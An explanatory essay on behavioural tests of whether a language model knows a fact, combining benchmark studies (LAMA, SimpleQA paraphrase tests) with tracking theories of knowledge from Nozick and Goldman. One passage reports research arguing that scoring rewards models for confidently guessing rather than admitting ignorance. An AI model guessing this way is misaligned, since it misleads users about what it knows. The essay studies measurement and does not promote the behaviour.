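# Behavioural tests of whether a language model knows a fact, and when they fail

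## Why one correct answer does not show that a model knows a fact

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers score these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. They use behavioural tests of knowledge to try to determine, from the answers alone, whether a model knows a particular fact or has merely produced the right words.

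A fact here is a true statement that links a subject to an object by a relation. For example, the English rock band Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Oasis is the subject, the Boardwalk is the object, and "first concert venue" is the relation. The example comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models get facts wrong. A model that names the Boardwalk may know the fact, or it may have guessed correctly by picking a well-known Manchester club.

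### How a model arrives at an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and from it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are numbers the model learned in training, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Training raises the probability of whichever token came next in the training text, and the formula has no term for whether a continuation is true.

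The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Generating an answer requires a rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step. Sampling picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities when the temperature setting is 1.

The choice of decoding method can decide whether the answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked "At which club did Oasis play their first concert?" and that each word is one token. For the first word, it gives "Manchester" a probability of 0.40 and "Boardwalk" 0.35. After "Manchester" it gives "Academy" 0.55 and "Apollo" 0.45, while after "Boardwalk" the answer ends. The Boardwalk is the most probable complete answer, at 0.35 against 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 for the Manchester Academy. But greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step, so it answers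 "Manchester Academy". Sampling would produce the Boardwalk about one time in three. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to doubt that a single generated answer can show what a model knows. Testers therefore either sample several answers per question (Calderon and colleagues sample eight) or use greedy decoding throughout, so that random sampling cannot explain a difference between two answers.

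A closed-book question is one the model must answer from its training alone, without search or supplied documents. If the model could look up the Boardwalk, a correct answer would show only that it can find and read a page.

Thinking is text that a model generates to work on a question before giving its final answer. Some models do this by default, and others do it when prompted to reason step by step. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so thinking can change the answer, and a careful tester records whether thinking was on.

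A language model produces hidden states at every layer, and these can carry information that never reaches the answer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues, for instance, trained one to predict whether a proposed answer was correct. Outsiders cannot use probes on the leading commercial models because the makers do not give them access to the models' inner workings, but they can still run behavioural tests, which require only the answers.

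### LAMA and the single blank

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (Language Model Analysis), a benchmark for testing what a model knows. LAMA turned each fact into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and the model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. Under the paper's definition, the model knew the fact if it ranked the right word first. Many later studies adopted this definition.

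The largest part of LAMA covered 41 relations, with up to 1,000 facts and one hand-written sentence pattern for each. The best model, Google's BERT-large, ranked the right word first in 32.3% of cases and in its top ten in around 60%.

LAMA counts a model as knowing a fact only if it ranks the correct answer first. In one of the printed examples, "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large ranked Rome just ahead of Florence, the correct answer. Both had a log probability of −1.8 to one decimal place, or roughly one chance in six. By LAMA's definition, the model did not know where Conti was born, but it would have if Florence had scored slightly higher.

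Petroni and colleagues described their scores as a lower bound, because another sentence pattern might have brought out more facts. They also warned that a good score did not mean BERT-large was right "for the right reasons".

### A right answer may be a guess

A procedure that ignores the subject and always names the most common object for the relation scores 22.0% on the same part of LAMA, about two thirds of BERT-large's score. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, traced this to lopsided data. For the relation "native language", more than half of the correct answers were French. When they gave each distinct answer equal weight, the procedure's score fell to 2.2%.

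A model can also guess from the subject's name. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, re-examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had treated as known to the model GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably rested on such cues. That count is an estimate, because they identified cues in the text and did not observe what the model used. But they also made up people with a name generator and found thousands of cases in which GPT-2 XL completed sentences about them consistently across several wordings, so the cue was enough even when there was no fact to recall.

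Newer models are far better informed, but the incentive to guess remains. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both training and evaluation reward guessing, and that models guess when uncertain, like students facing a hard exam.

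### A wrong answer may come from the wording

Jiang and colleagues gave BERT two sentences to complete about DirectX, Microsoft's graphics software for Windows. BERT's first choice was Intel for "DirectX is developed by ___" and Microsoft for "DirectX is created by ___". The researchers raised the smaller BERT model's accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by collecting better sentence patterns and combining their results, without changing the model.

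BERT gave Microsoft a probability of about 11% under both wordings, while the probability of Intel fell from about 35% under the first to 10% under the second. Microsoft came first under the second wording only because Intel became less likely, which suggests that the change in wording did not draw out hidden knowledge. A tester who looks only at the top answer would conclude that BERT lacks the fact in one case and knows it in the other, even though the probability of the correct answer hardly changed.

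A model may answer "Berlin" when completing "The capital of Germany is ___" but "Hamburg" when completing "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Defining Knowledge* and ask whether a model must get every paraphrase right to count as knowing the fact.

The problem did not end with BERT. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and used automatic checks to throw out rewordings that changed the meaning. They used greedy decoding, so the randomness of sampling played no part. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

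| Measure | Share of questions |
| --- | --- |
| Correct in the original wording | 38.3% |
| Correct on average over the wordings | 37.4% |
| Correct in every wording | 25.0% |
| Correct in at least one wording | 49.2% |

The average scores in the first two rows of the table are nearly equal, but rewording still changed the grades on many individual questions. About a third of the questions that GPT-4.1 first got right received a different grade under at least one rewording, and 20.4% of those it first got wrong were answered correctly under at least one. Faghih and colleagues read the last row as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows. It is an upper limit because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly, so some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses.

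Answers to multiple-choice questions can also depend on wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the correct option raised the accuracy of small models on school science questions by about 8 to 14%, and attributes a substantial fraction of the models' errors to mismatched phrasing. That explanation may well be right, but the comparison favours it. The researchers used the highest-scoring paraphrase of the correct option and left the wrong options unchanged, which would help even a model that knew no science.

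### Knowing, accuracy and calibration

Knowing, as used here, concerns whether a model's answers depend on a particular fact. Accuracy is the share of a set of questions that a model answers correctly, however it arrives at the answers. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its success rate. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right.

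A model can often answer correctly and be well calibrated without knowing the facts it is asked about. A model that always answered "French" to LAMA's native-language questions, with a confidence equal to the share of native French speakers in the set, would be right more than half the time and perfectly calibrated, but it would know nothing about any of the people. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper, argues that models which predict text well should be expected to produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

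Real models also tend to be poorly calibrated. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models score around 50% on SimpleQA, and note that every model tested in the benchmark's original study was overconfident.

### The two-part test

Asking more questions helps distinguish a model that knows a fact from one that guesses or fails because of the wording, provided that the questions differ in the right ways. The model's answer should change when the correct answer changes, and otherwise stay the same. This idea comes from tracking theories of knowledge in philosophy, which hold that a person who knows something has a belief that follows the facts.

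Checking that the answer stays the same under a change that should not matter is an invariance test. Checking that it changes when the question changes so that a different answer is correct is a sensitivity test, and the two questions it compares, which should differ as little as possible, form a contrast pair. For Oasis, the questions might be these:

| Question | Correct answer | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
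| At which club did Oasis play their first concert? | The Boardwalk | Original question |
| Which club hosted the first concert that Oasis ever gave? | The Boardwalk | Reworded: the answer should stay the same |
| At which club did the Smiths play their first concert? | The Ritz | Another band: the answer should change |
| Which famous band played their first concert at the Boardwalk club in Manchester? | Oasis | Reversed: the same fact from the other end |

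The test needs both a reworded question and a question about another band. A model with the habit of answering "the Boardwalk" for any Manchester band gets the first two questions right, and its answer stays the same when the wording changes. A question about the Smiths, also from Manchester, reveals the habit because the model gives the same answer again. A model that picks a Manchester club at random will often give different answers for the two bands, as it should, but it will also tend to change its answer when only the wording changes. The reversed question tests something else, because a model may name the club when given the band but fail to name the band when given the club. Whether such a model lacks the fact or stores it but cannot recall it is discussed later.

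The Clash would be a poor choice for the second band, because they played their first concert at the Black Swan in Sheffield, which was later renamed the Boardwalk. If a model answered "the Boardwalk" for both bands, we could not tell whether it was giving the same answer regardless of the band or knew the venue's later name.

Later sections apply each test to the Oasis fact, and they label any invented numbers as illustrations.

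## The philosophical basis: knowledge that follows the facts

Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief: a person knows a statement if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reasons for believing it. In 1963 the philosopher Edward Gettier described cases that meet all three requirements but do not seem like knowledge. In one case of this kind, a man has strong evidence that a colleague in his office owns a Ford, so he believes that someone in the office owns one. The colleague does not, but a stranger sitting in the same office does. The man has good reasons for his belief, but it is true only by luck.

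Tracking theories deal with such cases by considering what the person would have believed if the facts had been different. Behavioural tests of language models use a version of this idea, but vary the question instead of the facts.

### Nozick's four conditions

The best-known tracking theory comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of a text he first published in 1981, proposes that a person S knows a statement p when four conditions hold:

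1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. S would not believe p if p were false.
4. S would believe p if p were true.

The third is the sensitivity condition and the fourth is the adherence condition. A belief that meets both "tracks the truth", in Nozick's phrase. With $B(p)$ for "S believes that p" and a boxed arrow for "if the first were the case, the second would be", they are:

$$\neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B(p) \qquad\qquad p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; B(p)$$

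The arrow is weaker than logical entailment. S may meet the sensitivity condition even if, in some conceivable situation, p is false and S still believes it. The condition concerns only the situation that would have obtained if p had been false, which philosophers often describe as the closest possible world in which p is false, meaning the one most like the actual world. The man in the office fails the condition. If nobody there had owned a Ford, his evidence about the colleague would still have led him to believe that someone did.

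The first two conditions state that p is true and that S believes it. The adherence condition adds that S would still have believed p if minor circumstances had been different. Nozick illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Someone kills a country's dictator, and the newspapers report the death in their first edition. Then all the country's media falsely deny it, and everyone who hears the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One person misses the denial and goes on believing the truth. That person meets the sensitivity condition but would have given up the belief on hearing the denial, so Nozick concludes that the person does not know that the dictator is dead.

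Nozick also needed the adherence condition for a case in which a person floats in a tank while scientists stimulate the person's brain to produce the belief "I am floating in a tank". Being in the tank helps cause the belief, and the person would not have it outside the tank. But the scientists could just as easily have produced the opposite belief, so the person does not know that they are floating in a tank.

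The four conditions give the wrong result for a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her that he was well to spare her distress, so she would believe it either way. Yet she surely knows that he is well when she can see him. Nozick's solution was to hold fixed the method by which the person forms the belief. Baumann, in *Nozick’s defense of closure*, gives the revised conditions for a method M:

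- If p were false and S used M to settle whether p, S would not believe p on the basis of M.
- If p were true and S used M to settle whether p, S would believe p on the basis of M.

The grandmother forms her belief by looking at her grandson, and if he were sick, she would see that he was. What she would believe on her family's word no longer counts. Similarly, a tester who wants to know what a model has learned should not compare its closed-book answer with one it finds by searching the web, because the two answers come from different methods.

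### Telling the truth apart from the alternatives

The philosopher Alvin Goldman published a related account five years before Nozick, in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). He starts from an old sense of "know", in which knowing one thing from another means being able to tell them apart. He proposes that a person knows that p only if they can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant possible situation in which p is false.

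Goldman's main example is a man called Henry, who is driving through the countryside and naming things for his son. Henry has excellent eyesight, sees a barn in good light, and says it is a barn. Most people would say he knows this. But suppose Henry has just driven into a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He has not seen any of them yet, and the barn he points at is real. He has the same belief and the same evidence as before, and the barn still causes his belief. Goldman thinks most people would no longer say Henry knows, because Henry would also have called a fake a barn.

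In Goldman's second example, Sam sees Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy, in the street and correctly takes her to be Judy. If he would have taken Trudy for Judy as well, he does not know that it is Judy. He may know it if he can tell the twins apart, even if he cannot explain how.

Whether a person knows something depends partly on which alternatives are relevant. If a person had to rule out every logically possible alternative, nobody would know anything about the world, since anyone might be dreaming. Goldman asks whether a fake barn is a relevant possibility for Henry if the only fakes are in Sweden, or if a single fake once stood there and is now gone. He leaves open whether such questions have a correct answer. He observes that people tend to treat an alternative as relevant when it is likely, when it closely resembles the actual situation, or when someone has just mentioned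 it.

A third approach replaces sensitivity with safety. Ernest Sosa proposed it in 1999 and Duncan Pritchard later developed it. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it falsely, meaning that in nearby situations where they form the same belief in the same way, it is true. A belief can be safe without being sensitive, even though the safety condition sounds like the sensitivity condition in reverse. For example, your belief that you are not a brain in a tank is safe if you are not one in any nearby situation. But the belief is not sensitive, because if you were in the tank you would still believe that you were not.

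Safety has a weakness when applied to stable facts, such as the venue of an old concert. Topey points out in *Saving Sensitivity* that if p is true in all nearby situations and S believes it in all of them, the belief is automatically safe, even if it does not respond to the facts. A model that named the Boardwalk for every band would hold a safe belief about Oasis in this sense. Pritchard's later versions avoid this problem by also considering other beliefs S could easily have formed on the same basis. The model fails by that standard because the same habit gives a false answer about the Smiths.

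### Changing the world and changing the question

For the Oasis fact, the sensitivity condition requires that a model would not have named the Boardwalk if the band had played their first concert somewhere else. A model can meet this requirement because, if Oasis had first played at another club, newspapers and biographies would have named that club, and a model trained on them would probably have named it too.

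A tester cannot observe this by asking questions. Researchers could train a second model on text in which every source names a different club, but that would show only that the answer depends on the text, not that the text depends on what happened in Manchester. The sensitivity test replaces Oasis with the Smiths in the question but keeps the history the same.

Suppose everything a model read about first concerts came from a magazine writer who made up the venues but happened to be right about Oasis and the Smiths. The model names the Boardwalk for Oasis and the Ritz for the Smiths, however the question is worded, so it passes both parts of the behavioural test. But if Oasis had first played elsewhere, the writer would still have named the Boardwalk and the model would still repeat it, so the model fails Nozick's sensitivity condition.

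Suppose a model read many reliable articles about Oasis and learned to name the Boardwalk for any Manchester band. If Oasis had started at another club, the articles would have named that club and the model would have learned to name it instead. The model therefore meets the sensitivity condition for the Oasis fact. It also meets the adherence condition if it names the Boardwalk under every wording. But it gives the wrong answer for the Smiths, so it fails the sensitivity test.

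Real models behave in similar ways. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) describes "overshadowing", in which one settled body of text dominates so strongly that models keep giving the usual answer after a small change to the prompt has made that answer nonsensical. Applying Nozick's conditions to the original question alone would not reveal the problem.

Goldman's twins are a better model for what the tester does. Sam sees Judy on one day and Trudy on another, and we want to know whether he responds differently. The tester likewise asks about Oasis in one question and the Smiths in the next. "The person in front of me is Judy" becomes false when Trudy replaces Judy, just as "the band in this question first played at the Boardwalk" becomes false when the Smiths replace Oasis. Someone who responds to both items in the same way cannot tell them apart.

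Contrast pairs match Goldman's account only partly, as the magazine case shows. That model can tell Oasis from the Smiths, but it cannot tell a history in which Oasis started at the Boardwalk from one in which they started elsewhere. A person who got the venue from the same magazine would be in the same position. Contrast pairs therefore test whether a model can discriminate between subjects, not whether the sources behind its answer were reliable.

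Goldman's account also explains why the choice of the second question matters. Telling Oasis from Mozart is very weak evidence of knowledge, because a crude guess based on period and genre would separate them. Telling Oasis from the Smiths, another guitar band from Manchester, is harder. If, as Goldman allows, there is no single correct set of relevant alternatives, there may be no single correct set of contrast questions either. A claim that a model knows where Oasis first played is then best stated with the alternatives used to test it.

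The invariance test is closer to Nozick's account. His adherence condition covers nearby situations in which the fact is the same but small details differ, and a situation in which the tester worded the question differently is about as near as any could be. A model that answers correctly under one wording but not another resembles the person who believes the dictator is dead only because they missed the denial.

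This reading depends on treating both wordings as uses of the same method, and Nozick's account has a well-known difficulty with what counts as the same method. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, asks whether the grandmother's method was eyesight, looking at her grandson, looking at objects about twenty feet away, or looking at family members at 11:20 on a Thursday morning. Nozick gives no principled way to choose. For a model, the narrowest description would be "completing this exact question by greedy decoding", under which the model should give the same answer every time and so meet the adherence condition trivially. The broadest would be "answering questions", which also covers unrelated subjects such as algebra and cookery. Choosing a set of rewordings means choosing a description between these two, and a tester can at least make that choice explicit.

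| Condition or test | What varies | What knowledge requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity condition | The fact: Oasis start at another club | The model would not name the Boardwalk |
| Adherence condition | Minor circumstances, with the fact unchanged | The model would still name the Boardwalk |
| Safety | Nearby situations in which the model gives this answer in the same way | The answer is true in them |
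| Goldman's discrimination | The situation, within a set of relevant alternatives | The response differs when the statement is false |
| Sensitivity test | The band in the question | The answer changes to the other band's venue |
| Invariance test | The wording of the question | The answer stays the same |

### Facts that change after training

A model also differs from the knowers Nozick and Goldman had in mind in when it gets its information. Henry looks at the field while he forms his belief, so he would notice if someone replaced the barn with a tractor. A model's training ends on some date, and nothing that happens in the world after that can change its closed-book answers.

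In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) distinguishes two ways facts can constrain a model's output. People write, check and correct texts, and some effects of those corrections survive in a model trained on those texts. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. Live answerability requires a current route by which a new discrepancy can reach the output, such as a search result, a sensor or a failed test of a computer program. A model has a live route for a programming task if it runs its program, reads the error message and revises the program, but not if it writes the program once and stops, even if that program works.

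The same sentence can come from either kind of source. In Reynolds's example, a laboratory with calibrated instruments reports that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. A text-only model might produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in lab reports. The sentence is equally true in both cases, but only the laboratory has checks that could have exposed a mistake.

A closed-book question deliberately removes the live routes, so it measures only what the model inherited from training. This matters little for the Oasis fact, because the concert is in the past and its venue can't change. But a model that finished training in June might correctly name a city's mayor, and if the mayor resigned in July, the model would still give the same name. Even while the answer is true, an ordinary event could make it false without affecting the model. Contrast pairs will not expose this, because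 the model may correctly distinguish between the mayors of different cities as of June.

Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, to mean a pattern of support that makes some successes likely to hold up under checks and in neighbouring cases. He attributes this support to the whole arrangement of a model and the tools, records and reviewers connected to it. A model's closed-book results and its results with a search engine are therefore about two different arrangements.

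### Objections to tracking

Some truths, such as that 97 is prime, could not have been false. The sensitivity condition says that if a claim were false, the person would not believe it. On the standard reading of such conditionals, this is vacuously true when the claim could not have been false, so anyone who believes that 97 is prime meets the condition, including someone who guessed. Topey responds by widening the range of situations to consider. Topey argues that when people ask whether their own belief is right by luck, they should consider any situation they cannot definitively rule out by reasoning alone, even if it later turns out to be impossible. Someone who has not worked out whether 97 is prime should therefore consider the possibility that it is not.

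Testers can avoid the difficulty by departing from Nozick and changing the question, which does not require an impossible world. For example, they can ask whether 97 is prime and then whether 91 is. A model that calls every odd number prime unless it ends in 5 gets 97 right and 91 wrong, since 91 is 7 times 13.

A more serious objection is that Nozick's account violates closure, the principle that if a person knows p, competently infers q from it and so comes to believe q, then the person knows q. Most philosophers accept this principle. When Nozick is sitting in Jerusalem, he knows by his own conditions that he is awake on a chair there. This implies that he is not in a tank on Alpha Centauri, where scientists are stimulating him to believe that he is in Jerusalem. But if he were in that tank, he would still believe that he was not, so by the same conditions he does not know that he is not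 in the tank.

Nozick accepted this result and thought it explained why scepticism is persuasive. In his view, the sceptic is right that we do not know we are outside the tank, but wrong to infer that we do not know where we are sitting. Many philosophers found this result unacceptable. Baumann writes that if anything is "the killer objection" to Nozick's account, it is the denial of closure.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave a version without science fiction. Suppose that people in Henry's district can fake barns of any colour except red, and Henry is looking at a real red barn. If there were no red barn there, he would not believe that there was one. But if there were no barn at all, there might be a white fake, which he would believe was a barn. By Nozick's conditions, Henry therefore knows that he sees a red barn but not that he sees a barn.

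Something similar can happen with a model that names the right club for Oasis, the Smiths and other bands, but says "Manchester" whenever someone asks in which city a British guitar band first played. Its answers about the club pass the sensitivity test, but its answers about the city fail because it also says "Manchester" for Blur, who started elsewhere. It seems odd to conclude that the model knows Oasis first played at the Boardwalk in Manchester but does not know that they first played in Manchester.

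One reply again appeals to the method by which the belief is formed. If Henry infers that there is a barn from seeing a red barn, a white fake would not trigger his method, so his belief tracks the truth after all. Likewise, if the model works out the city from the club in its thinking, it is not using the habit that misleads it about Blur. Baumann finds that this reply leads to an impasse, because defenders of Nozick can describe the method so that Henry knows, critics can describe it so that he does not, and neither side has an argument for its own description. Baumann also argues that Nozick was really defending a more complex form of closure.

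*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* offers a different repair, in which a true belief is knowledge if the person's reasons for it would not have held had the belief been false. The paper argues that closure then holds. Tests of the model would then focus on what its answer about the city rests on, which is harder to establish from behaviour than the answer itself. A tester can avoid the dispute by testing the club and the city separately.

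Barrington presents thirteen counterexamples to Nozick, and in some of them people know things without tracking them. Barrington is certain that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation as he drank the hemlock. Barrington would still believe this in the very remote situations where Socrates was thinking about it, so the belief is not sensitive, although few things are better known. In another case, a bomb destroys an entire country, and an official concludes that a friend there is dead. Unknown to anyone, a person could have survived by standing on their head, covered in tin foil, with a mouthful of tomato juice, humming the birthday song. A world in which the friend happened to do this is closer to the actual one than a world in which the bomb never fell. The official would still believe in that world that the friend was dead, so Nozick's account implies that the official does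 not know it.

In most of the other cases, a person's belief tracks the truth but is not knowledge. A student sitting an exam has asked a roommate, who is supposed to be in the room above, to stamp on the floor if it hails. The student hears pounding, takes it for the roommate and concludes that it is hailing. It is, but there is no room above, and the sound is the hail on the roof. The student's belief follows the weather, even though the student is wrong about what made the sound. In a second case, a woman dislikes a doctor so much that she believes the opposite of whatever he says. The doctor has been lying to her out of similar spite, so her beliefs are true and would have changed if the facts had.

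Cases of tracking without knowing are more troubling for testing, because they suggest that a model could pass every behavioural test for a reason that has little to do with knowing. Some are less persuasive than others. Barrington grants that one case, in which a patient trusts a medical test that appears discredited but is accurate, assumes that evidence matters to knowledge, which Nozick would deny. Baumann adds that Nozick did not intend his conditions as a final definition.

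The counterexamples mainly undermine the claim that tracking and knowledge are the same thing, and the behavioural tests do not depend on that claim. Topey regards a belief's sensitivity as a useful but imperfect proxy for something more basic, its responsiveness to the part of the world it is about. Similarly, a high temperature is good evidence of infection even though some people have one without the other, and a doctor who knows the exceptions can look for them.

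### Why behaviour counts as evidence of belief

Nozick's second condition is that the person believes the statement, and it is not obvious that a language model believes anything. Dispositional theories hold that believing something means being disposed to speak, act and reason in certain ways, so a tester who adopts one can apply the condition without first deciding what goes on inside the model.

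The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic illustration in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, object when others deny it and draw conclusions from it, but will also skate warily and warn people off. If a skater announces that the ice is thin and then races across it, we have reason to doubt that they believe it. On this view, belief shows in a pattern of behaviour across many situations, and a single sentence is weak evidence of it. That is why it makes sense to ask a model more than one question.

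According to Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), to believe that p is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. A model's answer is therefore evidence of what it believes only when combined with an assumption about its aims, and the assumption that it is trying to answer correctly may be false.

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Eric Schwitzgebel described each belief as a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. These include dispositions to speak and act in certain ways and to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise on learning that the belief is false. A person may have only some of these dispositions, and then there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they hold the belief. This account fits a model that names the Boardwalk in response to seven out of ten wordings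 of a question better than a strict division into believing and not believing does. But behavioural tests can't check the whole cluster, because a model's answers do not show whether it has any experiences.

L. A. Paul (January 2026) treats knowledge as holding information and using it. Asking a model questions most directly tests how it uses information. In representational theories of belief, the internal state that holds the information matters more, and defenders of these theories can cite the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which answers sensibly by looking up stored replies.

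### Five definitions and a survey

Not everyone who applies philosophy to language models starts from tracking. Fierro and colleagues, who asked whether a model must get every paraphrase right, took five accounts of knowledge from the philosophical literature and formulated a version of each for language models:

| Account | Philosopher | Central idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True belief | Crispin Sartwell | Knowledge is believing what is true |
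| Justified true belief | Robert Nozick, in their classification | The believer also needs a justification |
| Knowledge as basic | Timothy Williamson | Knowledge is a state of its own kind, with no analysis into belief plus other parts |
| Virtue | Linda Zagzebski | The belief must come from intellectual virtue |
| Predictive accuracy | J. L. Austin | Someone who knows can predict correctly |

Of these accounts, behavioural tests are most useful for true belief and predictive accuracy, where correct and stable answers are much of what is required. For justified true belief, a tester also needs to learn what supports the answer, and a model's own explanation may not report that accurately. Virtue is even harder to judge from answers, since it concerns the believer's character or motives.

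The classification of Nozick is misleading. His account has no separate justification condition, and he offered the sensitivity condition to exclude Gettier's cases, which had shown that justified true belief was not enough for knowledge. A footnote in the paper presents Gettier's 1963 article as a challenge to Nozick, whose account appeared 18 years later. The label has some basis because, as Topey notes, Nozick suggested that any belief that meets his two tracking conditions is thereby justified. But classifying him this way leaves tracking off the list, although it is the account that most resembles the practice of changing a question to see whether the answer changes.

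Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models can know anything. The two professions were split over whether models know. Two respondents could expect the same answers from a model and still disagree about whether it knows, if one requires a justification and the other requires only a true belief.

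## Checking that rewording does not change the answer

To run an invariance test, a tester writes several versions of a question and checks that they all have the same correct answer. The tester then collects the model's answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and scores how much they agree. Choices at each step can change the result.

### Writing and checking the versions

The versions can differ in wording, format, language or surrounding text:

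| Change | A version of the Oasis question |
| --- | --- |
| Wording | Which club hosted the first concert that Oasis ever gave? |
| Format | Band: Oasis. Club where they played their first concert: |
| Language | Dans quel club Oasis a-t-il donné son premier concert ? |
| Irrelevant text | Many bands start out in small venues. At which club did Oasis play their first concert? |

A reworded question is unsuitable if it gives a hint or asks for something slightly different. "Which Manchester club hosted the first Oasis concert?" rules out every club outside Manchester. "Where did Oasis first play?" can be answered correctly with "Manchester" rather than the name of the club.

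In recent studies, a language model usually writes the reworded versions, and the researchers then filter them. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write theirs and dropped any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since such a version hardly tests anything. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information, and a second model checked that the original and the version implied each other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed that both questions asked the same thing in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A few percent of the versions may therefore still have changed the question.

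Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, added a check for hints. For a correct answer $A$, an original question $Q$ and a reworded version $V$, they calculated

$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

A paraphrase that gives the answer away pushes this measure above zero, and their paraphrases stayed close to zero on average. They also found that about ten paraphrases per question were enough to sort the model's errors in nearly the same way as the full set of 30.

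Tests that add irrelevant text to a question need separate rules for that text. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) placed a sentence before each question, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. Each sentence had to be on the question's topic but irrelevant to the answer, and the sentences had to differ from one another.

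### Collecting and merging the answers

A tester who samples answers, rather than using greedy decoding, needs several for each version to separate the effect of the rewording from chance.

The tester then merges equivalent answers, because a program that only compares strings will count "NYC" and "New York City" as a disagreement. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same tasks under 12 templates, which differed in the instructions and the answer format. On a set of school science questions, most of the apparent sensitivity of Google's Gemma 2 to the template came from the grading. When an automatic rule chose the answer from the probabilities of the options, Gemma's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged Gemma's written answers, the standard deviation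 fell to half a point.

Testers who merge differently worded answers must also decide how much detail to require. "Manchester" and "the Boardwalk", a club in Manchester, do not contradict each other, but a tester who merges them will not notice that the model failed to name the club in one answer. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) converts answers in different languages into English before comparing them.

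### Scoring agreement

Suppose a model answers $n$ versions of a question and gives answer $a$ to $k_a$ of them. Two common scores are

$$\text{pairwise consistency} = \frac{\sum_a k_a(k_a-1)}{n(n-1)} \qquad\qquad \text{majority share} = \frac{\max_a k_a}{n}$$

Pairwise consistency is the share of all pairs of versions that receive the same answer. Suppose a model answers four versions of the Oasis question with "the Boardwalk" three times and "the Haçienda" once. Four versions make six pairs, and the answers agree in three of them, so pairwise consistency is 50%. The most common answer appears in three of the four versions, so the majority share is 75%. A percentage labelled only "consistency" is therefore hard to interpret, because it could be either measure.

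The majority share also does not reflect how the other answers are spread. The answer sets A, A, B, B and A, A, B, C both have a majority share of 50%, but pairwise consistency is 33% for the first and 17% for the second.

Neither formula contains the correct answer, so a tester has to report accuracy separately. Accuracy can't stand in for consistency either. Suppose one model answers only the first five of ten questions correctly, and another answers only the last five correctly. Each scores 50%, but they do not agree on a single question. The same can happen to one model under two wordings. In the results of Faghih and colleagues, the small model Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, both with the original wording and by majority vote across the wordings. Yet for 23.1% of the questions, the majority grade differed from the original grade. (The grades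 were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.)

McNemar's test can miss changes in a model's answers when questions are reworded. Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, gave 24 models four versions of 108 simple logic questions and used this test to compare the results across versions. They found few significant differences and concluded that the models' behaviour was largely invariant. But if $b$ questions change from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the test statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, which is zero whenever $b$ equals $c$. A model that loses 20 correct answers and gains 20 others therefore counts as unchanged.

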